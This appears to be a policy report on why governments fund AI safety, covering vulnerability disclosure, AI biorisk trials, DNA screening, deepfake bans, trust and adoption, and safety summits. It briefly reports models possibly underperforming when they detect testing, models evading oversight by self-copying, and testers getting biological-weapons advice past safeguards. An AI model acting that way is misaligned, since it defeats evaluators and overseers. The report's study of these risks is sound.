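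If Mythos finds a flaw in a system that only the NSA uses, the agency has every reason to fix it. If the flaw is in a router that both American hospitals and Chinese ministries use, the agency has to choose between reporting it to the manufacturer and keeping it secret. Reporting it leads to a patch that protects the hospitals, but also the ministries. Keeping it secret lets the NSA spy on the ministries, but leaves the hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

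The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies. Officials had considered ten of these flaws in earlier years without disclosing them. The office did not know how many of the 39 had been patched.

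The number of flaws the government kept is classified, so the public cannot calculate what share it disclosed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* also reports that loopholes let agencies keep some flaws out of the process.

AI should make keeping a flaw secret less attractive, because others are more likely to find it too. If the chance of someone else finding it is 5% a year, the flaw has about a 77% chance of staying secret for five years. At 50% a year, that falls to about 3%. An agency with Mythos can also replace a disclosed flaw more easily. But it may instead hurry to use its secret flaws before they become worthless. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raises this possibility, although its author reports having no substantial background in cybersecurity.

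Supporters of offensive work say that it also strengthens defence. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* reported that a source close to Anthropic made this argument to the Financial Times, saying that America's adversaries could build similar tools. An agency that practises attacks will better understand what it has to defend against. That is a reason to build the capability, but not to leave a flaw in a hospital's router unfixed once the agency has found it.

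## Protecting people from biological misuse, fraud and abuse

A contagious disease can cross borders within days, so a government that stops someone from engineering one protects people everywhere. Most other harms from AI misuse spread much less. A ban on sexual deepfakes mainly protects people in the countries that enforce it, and a warning about a telephone scam protects the people who hear it. A country therefore gets most of the benefit of its own bans and warnings, but only a small share of the benefit of preventing a pandemic. That share can still be large enough to justify acting, because a pandemic would kill the country's own citizens too.

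### What AI adds to the biological threat

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, no AI-enabled biological attack had happened by February 2026. The main worry is that language models could give dangerous skills to people who have a motive but no training.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

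The core tasks were too hard for nearly everyone. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the group without AI, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

These results don't rule out that AI helps novices. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so those filters don't explain the weak result. But the participants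 had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. If the novices failed partly because of this advice, and not only because they lacked hands-on skill, a more accurate model could help novices more.

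AI already helps novices more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a separate test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models tested alone may have scored higher than novices with AI partly because they were newer, but novices also seem not to use a model's full ability. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

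Developers have to decide how cautious to be without that evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their judgements. OpenAI kept a 2026 model in its "High" category for biological risk, which requires stronger safeguards, while describing the model's help as "modest". Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones that could do far more damage. For one 2026 model, Anthropic said it had become "less clear" that it could rule out CB-2. It judged that another model had not crossed CB-2, and reported that no plan in its trial both benefited greatly from AI and was likely to succeed. These are companies' judgements of their own products, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

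### Where governments and companies can intervene

Governments and companies can try to prevent a biological attack or prepare to limit its damage. Some of these measures depend more than others on everyone else's cooperation.

| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | Can one lax country defeat it? | Can one open model defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Developers | Everyone | Yes, if a capable developer is based there | Yes, if the model is capable enough |
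| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers and their customers | Everyone | Largely, if its suppliers sell abroad | Not alone, but AI can make dangerous orders harder to recognise |
| Disease surveillance | Mostly governments | The country itself, then those it warns | In part, because outbreaks there may go unnoticed | No |
| Vaccine development | Governments and drug companies | Anyone who can get doses | No | Only by helping to create a disease that the vaccine does not cover |
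| Stockpiles | The government that buys them | Mostly its own population | No | Only by helping to create a disease that the supplies cannot treat |

Safeguards in a model cost the developer money and may also block some useful answers to legitimate biologists. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claims a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. Even at that rate, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. But real attempts are not independent, Meta could ban the user long before the fiftieth, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

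Several outside experts who test chatbots for AI companies have been more critical. They told the New York Times that the models had given them detailed advice on biological weapons, and one compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

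Open release is a harder problem because a developer cannot monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers then restored some of the missing ability with further training. They also cite a survey of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. However, a design on a computer can harm people only after someone turns it into physical material.

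### Screening synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers or print it on a benchtop machine. To screen an order, a supplier checks it against known dangerous sequences and investigates the customer if it finds a match. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes as the head of a supplier that already does this. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Suppliers therefore have the same incentive to free ride as the countries in the earlier examples.

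The United States has tried to change that incentive through research funding. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal life-science funding, and a May 2025 order told officials to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of this funding must then buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software the standards agency NIST must verify. Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

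But privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone. NIST's duties under the policy depend on funding it may not get. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some of the wording vague but still expected the policy to make misuse harder.

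Partial coverage is a serious weakness. If nine of ten suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who knows which one doesn't can avoid the checks, so the risk falls by much less than 90%. The same is true of countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the size of the American market could help, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to adopt American standards. That would spread screening without a treaty. However, the current policy allows a supplier to screen orders from American grant holders and no one else.

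A bill before the US Senate, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would go further by directing the commerce secretary to regulate the industry. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it, since a law would impose the same costs on their less careful competitors. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group.

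Screening would need to improve even if it were universal. Most systems look for similarities to known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can produce a sequence that looks different but keeps a dangerous function. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

### Preparing for an outbreak

Disease surveillance, vaccines and stockpiles can help against both natural and engineered diseases, so a government gets some benefit from them even if nobody attempts an attack. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospital readiness for this reason. But the Trump administration had scaled back some biodefence funding by April 2026, according to SFist.

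Surveillance protects other countries only if the country that finds an outbreak reports it, and reporting can harm that country. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. A vaccine's design can help any country able to manufacture the vaccine, but each dose protects one person and a government can keep its doses at home.

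Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab aims to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Other countries will benefit if the lab improves the companies' safeguards, but they will benefit less from any British vaccine they cannot buy.

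A government that doubts whether others will screen DNA orders has good reason to build up its own stockpile. But if it stockpiles instead of screening, it may protect its citizens without making an attack less likely.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud and image-based abuse already have many victims. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, about a third more than in 2023, though that total includes crimes that did not involve AI. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the American reporting system for online child abuse, received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. These figures count reports rather than confirmed victims.

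Protecting one country from fraud may do little for others and can make them worse off. If British banks get better at detecting cloned voices, a criminal gang may start calling Canadians instead. Arresting the gang would protect both countries, but it often requires help from the police where the gang is based.

The newest rule on sexual deepfakes is an EU ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban also applies to services that fail to guard adequately against this use (Entrevue, *Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026), so a general chatbot can fall under it. The EU approach could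 prevent an image from being made, while the American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, after they have already been shared.

Enforcement had hardly begun when the ban took effect. Nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank's research reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators EU law had required 15 months earlier. However, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools off their services.

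People outside the EU may benefit if a company changes its product everywhere, but not if it only blocks European users. The ban will be hard to enforce against websites based abroad, and an app store cannot remove an open model that somebody runs at home. These gaps weaken the ban less than they would weaken a biological safeguard, because stopping even half of these images would spare many people, while a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could harm millions.

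### Do visible victims crowd out rarer catastrophes?

The EU ban followed an outcry over Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, which had made sexual images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. A German study found deepfake pornography associated with fifty members of the European Parliament. Lawmakers could see who had suffered, which tools were responsible and what a ban might achieve before the next election. By contrast, if DNA screening prevents a pandemic, the people it saves will never know, so they are unlikely to thank anyone.

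This could lead governments to neglect rare catastrophes, but research has mostly examined the opposite concern, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that exposing people to stories about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. This suggests that people can worry about both, but it does not show that stories about deepfakes leave concern about pandemics unchanged. It is also weak evidence about budgets, where money spent on one problem is not available for the other.

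*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in the usual distraction argument. The reverse argument, that attention to deepfakes distracts from catastrophic risks, should be tested in the same way. It requires that this attention takes money or staff away from catastrophic risks, and that those risks would otherwise have received them. The biological evidence establishes neither step. The new American screening policy was late and may lack funding, but nothing suggests that deepfakes were the cause. The policy came out less than a month before the EU ban took effect, so both problems were getting official attention at the same time.

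Work on common harms seems more likely to displace work on rarer risks inside a small agency. The EU's AI Office shares responsibility for enforcing the deepfake ban and also oversees the most capable general-purpose models. If it moved specialists from testing those models to handling complaints about undressing apps, it would do less work on rarer risks. If it gained staff because of the ban, it might be able to do more of both.

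Some work could also serve both purposes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms to society can make existential risks worse. If so, reducing present harms may help with larger dangers, but the paper does not estimate by how much. A regulator that learns to investigate an AI company over deepfakes may be better at investigating one over biological safeguards. It would still need biologists, and a deepfake complaint would not show whether a model could help someone make a virus.

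## Public trust and the domestic AI market

Governments often argue that AI safety is good for business because evidence of safety makes people trust AI, people who trust AI use it more, and wider use raises output and therefore tax revenue. If every step holds, a government that pays for safety work gets some of its money back.

The argument depends on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, for example by acting on its advice or giving it personal data. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. An advertising campaign can raise trust without making products safer, but people who then rely on a bad product may lose money or get hurt. A country gains most from justified trust, meaning trust that matches how well a system works.

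### When buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how hidden defects can drive good products off the market. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a safe AI product is worth £100 to a buyer and costs £70 to make, while an unsafe one is worth £20 and costs £10. Half the products on sale are safe, but buyers don't know which half. A buyer will pay at most the average value:

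0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × £20 = £60

This does not cover the £70 cost of making a safe product, so companies stop making them. Once buyers realise this, they will pay no more than £20, the value of an unsafe product. If an inspector could identify safe products for £10 each, a company could make and certify one for £80 and sell it for up to £100. Companies could also keep selling safe products without inspection if these made up at least 62.5% of the market, because the average product would then be worth at least £70.

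*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) tested how 330 people behaved in a simplified market of this kind. Over 30 rounds, participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each round they could answer themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A right answer earned 30 coins. The researchers assumed that a typical person would be right 55% of the time, which would earn them an average of 16.5 coins a round.

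When six of the ten systems were bad, picking one at random earned an average of 13.5 coins, so the typical person did better working alone. Some participants also saw each system's accuracy score, which identified two-thirds of the bad systems. Picking from the rest would earn an average of 19.5 coins.

In the experiment, the scores helped participants avoid bad AI systems and earn more, except when nearly all the systems were bad. But participants did not use AI more often. Even those who could identify every good system used one only about 58% of the time, and so earned around 20% less than they could have. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it could not test whether better information keeps safe products on the market.

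### Do low-trust countries use AI less?

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it at least every few months. People who trusted AI more tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48. This does not show that trust leads to use, since people who find AI useful may come to trust it.

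Trust and use are also higher together when groups of countries are compared. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that people in emerging economies may have more to gain from AI, which would encourage trust and use.

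However, the survey relied on online panels, which overrepresent young, urban and university-educated people in emerging economies. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) instead estimates AI use from data collected by the company's products, adjusted for differences such as internet access. It estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The survey had found higher use in poorer countries.

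| Country | Willing to trust AI, survey | Use AI at least every few months, survey | Use generative AI, Microsoft estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 65% | 91% | 70.1% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% | 48.6% |
| South Korea | 44% | 61% | 37.1% |
| United States | 41% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Poland | 41% | 69% | 31.0% |
| Ireland | 38% | 56% | 48.4% |
| France | 33% | 51% | 47.8% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 43% | 42.1% |

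The survey covered 23 of the top 25 economies in Microsoft's ranking. Across these, the correlation between trust measured by the survey and AI use in Microsoft's data is about 0.5. Without the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, it is close to zero. The comparison leaves out countries with low use, which could hide a relationship, but low trust has not kept France or the Netherlands from using AI widely.

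Denmark and Romania also fit the theory poorly. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) cite figures from the EU's statistics office, which surveys the whole population, showing that 48.4% of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. Yet 41% of Danes and 45% of Romanians were willing to trust AI. Lucau and colleagues think digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work or in education fit the gap in use better than trust does, although two countries are too few to settle the question.

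Trust and use have also moved in opposite directions over time. In 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Use might have grown faster if trust had not fallen. But the fall in trust may have been healthy if people had learned from experience that chatbots invent facts.

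### What experiments show about cause and effect

Four in five people in the Melbourne survey said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as independent checks and human oversight. Such answers are a weak guide to behaviour, because respondents can say yes without having to act on it.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment in which giving employers information about automation raised their plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. Among people who did not know about AI tools for tax work, the information raised the share who clicked a link to learn more by only 2.4 points. The experiment did not concern safety, but it suggests that new information can change people's plans more than their actions.

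Openness can also reduce trust. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. Safety evidence can have a similar effect when the results are bad. AISI found that two OpenAI models could break into a hardened network, which is useful for a bank to know but not reassuring. If the bank delays buying an AI agent as a result, its trust will be better justified, but it will adopt AI more slowly.

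None of these experiments measured whether better safety evidence raises adoption across a country, though the economic argument depends most on this effect.

### From adoption to tax revenue

Invented figures can illustrate the possible gains. Suppose a safety programme raises the share of people who trust AI by 5 percentage points, and each point of trust raises adoption by 0.3 points. Adoption then rises by 1.5 points. If each new user produces 2% more, national output rises by 0.03%. In a £3 trillion economy, roughly the size of Britain's, that is £900 million a year, or £315 million in revenue if the government collects 35% of it in tax. Even a small effect could therefore pay for a lot of safety research, but the government gains no revenue this way if trust has no effect on adoption.

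Some of the gain can also go abroad. When a French company pays for an American model, part of the money becomes American revenue. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* notes that the United States leads in AI infrastructure but not in adoption. The country can still profit from AI that foreigners use.

### How governments try to build a trusted market

The EU justifies its AI Act partly on economic grounds. Article 1 says the law aims to improve the EU's internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, as well as to protect health, safety and rights. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must then put the EU's CE mark on the product, which could help buyers tell safe products from unsafe ones.

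Buyers will have to wait for that help because an amending law postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. Nobody can yet say whether the duties will raise trust or adoption.

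Britain has tried to build an industry in AI assurance, which includes testing and auditing AI systems. In November 2024 the government estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold assurance, though only 84 specialised in it, and that they employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. It thought the industry could add more than £6.5 billion a year by 2035. Britain gains from these jobs and exports even if foreign customers get most of the safety benefits. But the figures measure sales of assurance, not whether it works, and an auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient.

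Certificates also achieve little if buyers ignore them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that this could happen but replies that labels in other sectors matter because of the policies and market conditions around them. A government could create such conditions by refusing to buy uncertified AI for its hospitals. Connecticut has taken a smaller step with a pilot programme in which independent organisations will check AI systems against the state's safety objectives.

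The full title of South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, refers to building a foundation for trust. The law requires labels on AI-generated content and extra safeguards for systems that could seriously affect people's lives. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korean use of generative AI rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, the largest rise among the top 25 countries in Microsoft's ranking. The law may help sustain adoption, but use had already surged in 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

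### The case against more rules

Safety rules can slow adoption by making AI more expensive or keeping products off the market. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the AI Act would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or roughly 5–9% of the system's value in total. Fixed costs per sale are higher for small companies that sell few copies.

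Experience with the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, suggests the effects can be large. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have mishandled personal data, so removing them may have had some benefit. The effects of a privacy law are also only a partial guide to those of AI rules.

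Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model of one AI developer that supplies several competing firms. In the model, a minimum safety standard makes companies invest more in safety, but a strict one also cuts their profits, which might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Microsoft's ranking does not clearly support either side. In early 2026, Ireland, France and Spain, which are subject to the AI Act, ranked fourth to sixth, while the United States, which has no comparable federal law, ranked 21st. But the Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so the ranking cannot show that those duties are harmless.

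### Accidents abroad

A technology's failure in one country can reduce trust in it elsewhere, because people often judge a technology by its worst failures. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors and brought forward the closure of the rest, though no German plant had had a similar accident. If an American medical chatbot harmed patients, a British hospital might put off buying one, especially if both products ran on the same model.

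This gives Britain a reason to care about safety in the United States. But Britain could also protect its own market by persuading buyers that British certificates are reliable. If it succeeded, an accident abroad might even bring British companies more customers. The more a country can separate its reputation from everyone else's, the less it gains commercially from making foreign AI safer.

### Why buyers reward visible safety

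A company that uses a customer-service chatbot will soon notice if it gives bad advice about refunds. If one answer in 100 is wrong, 1,000 conversations should produce about ten mistakes, and the company can switch to a better product. Buyers can't compare products this way when the danger is a catastrophe that may never happen, because ten years without one would be very likely whether the annual risk was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

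Most of the harm would also fall on people who had not bought the product. Suppose a safeguard lowers the annual chance of a £10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. It prevents an average of £10 million of harm a year, or about an eighth of a penny for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If a developer's 100 million customers each paid for their own share of the benefit, the developer would collect only £125,000 a year. If the safeguard cost £1 million a year, the developer would lose £875,000 a year by adopting it, even though the harm prevented would be worth ten times the cost.

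In Tsoy's model, a developer may invest too little even in preventing everyday errors, because the firms that use its AI keep part of the gain. The model excludes catastrophic risks, where the developer would capture a much smaller share of the gain from prevention. A government that funds safety to build a trusted market therefore has good reason to pay for tests of medical chatbots and hiring software, but little commercial reason to pay for research on losing control of future models. Tools that also have an everyday use are an exception. A bank, for example, might buy software that monitors and stops AI agents just to keep one from emptying a customer's account.

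## Influence through summits, expertise and technical standards

AI safety work can also give a government influence over what other countries do about AI, which has practical uses at home. A country that helps write an international rule can keep the rule close to what its own companies already do, and its officials hear about new dangers sooner if foreign developers consult them. But this influence is hard to measure, because a government that hosts a summit will claim credit for whatever follows, including things that would have happened anyway.

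Governments mainly gain influence by four routes:

| Route | What the state puts in | What it may gain | What would show the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting negotiations | Staff, a venue and diplomatic effort | Control of the agenda and the first draft | Other states pursue the host's priorities after its turn ends |
| Expert testing | Salaries, computing time and secure laboratories | Early access to models and a say in how others test them | A developer changes a product, or another government adopts the tests |
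| Writing technical standards | Engineers' time over several years | Standards close to domestic practice | Domestic companies spend less on adapting than foreign rivals |
| Setting market rules | Regulators, and perhaps some lost trade | Foreign companies that follow the rules everywhere | Products change in countries where the rules do not apply |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more have followed.

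| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China signed neither text | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories, including China, France and India, but not the US or Britain | One item in a broad statement |
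| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China and Britain | A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, ministers listed the summit's other results: leading companies had published safety policies, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science, and Britain had launched the institute now called AISI. Britain could have set up AISI without a summit. The science report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, is better evidence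 of influence because other governments still support it.

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promise on safety. In a statement included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit.

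That summit, in Paris, set no thresholds. DW reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. According to Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration*, Downing Street said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in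 UK national interests".

Britain's refusal shows how quickly a host's influence can fade. Britain had started the summit series, yet 15 months later it could not get a text it was willing to sign. France and India had their own priorities, and each controlled the agenda when it hosted.

The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and several voluntary projects, including a shared collection of testing tools. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. The number of signatories rose from 29 at the British summit to 92 in New Delhi as the texts' safety content shrank. A weaker text is easier to sign, but Britain had also invited far fewer countries.

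Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. The Swiss government sees it as a chance to help shape the international debate, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. It expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs and has dropped the usual meeting of heads of state and government to limit costs, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Hosting gives Switzerland a leading role for little money, but governments may find it harder to agree on demanding commitments without their leaders present.

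### Singapore's role

Singapore has no leading AI developer and only about 6 million people, but it has become a regular meeting place for safety researchers from rival countries. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on research priorities. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

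*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It also argues that rivals have "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that each would gain from sharing. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison is imperfect because aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, while no international body has similar power over an AI model.

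Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, this time including staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. They added a fourth area of research, on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, whose ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

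Singapore's government does much of the organising. Four of the seven people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition work for the country's communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. In return, Singapore gets regular contact with developers and officials on both sides of the US–China rivalry, and attention for subjects that matter to its economy. The contributors concluded that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to using AI agents. Singapore, as a trading and financial centre, has an obvious interest in removing those obstacles.

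The companion report discusses Singapore's approach to governing agents alongside those of the United States, China and the EU. This is weak evidence of influence because Singapore helped to produce the report, even though it looks like a large gain for a small state. Stronger evidence would be a foreign government funding research because of the consensus, or a developer changing how it deployed agents. The contributors describe the 2026 document as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and nobody has to act on it. They also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a better list of research priorities would not have been enough.

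Singapore can host meetings between the United States and China partly because it is not trying to build the most powerful models, so neither country gives up a lead in AI by attending.

### Testers whom others consult

AISI's early access to models gives Britain influence that does not depend on summits. If its testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they can tell the developer in time to fix it before launch. In 2024 AISI also released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. Anyone who builds on Inspect makes British methods a little more standard, regardless of which agreements their government has signed.

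AISI was still testing OpenAI's most capable models late in 2026, although Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) had argued that Britain's refusal to sign in Paris would hurt its standing on AI safety. Companies seem to care more about what the testers can do than about what the government has signed. Australia, by contrast, endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, but OpenAI still took almost three months to tell it about the Medicare breach.

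The main weakness of this route is that access is often voluntary. The developers that matter most to AISI are American, so Britain cannot easily compel them to hand over a model, and testers who want future access may hesitate to embarrass a company. Even if AISI warns a developer that a model is dangerous, the developer usually decides whether to release it.

### How engineers write an AI standard

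A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring a model's error rate. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. A new standard usually takes about three years to develop.

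Suppose South Korea wants a standard for checking that an operator can stop an AI agent. Its standards body proposes the project, and work begins if enough members vote for it and promise to send experts. A working group, often mostly company engineers, writes a draft. National bodies comment, and the group revises the draft until it has settled most objections.

The draft then goes to a formal vote, with one vote per country. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 40 participating members and no others vote, 11 votes against will block the draft, so a country that dislikes it at this stage needs ten others on its side. Two years earlier, that country might have changed the wording by sending an engineer to the working group with a good argument.

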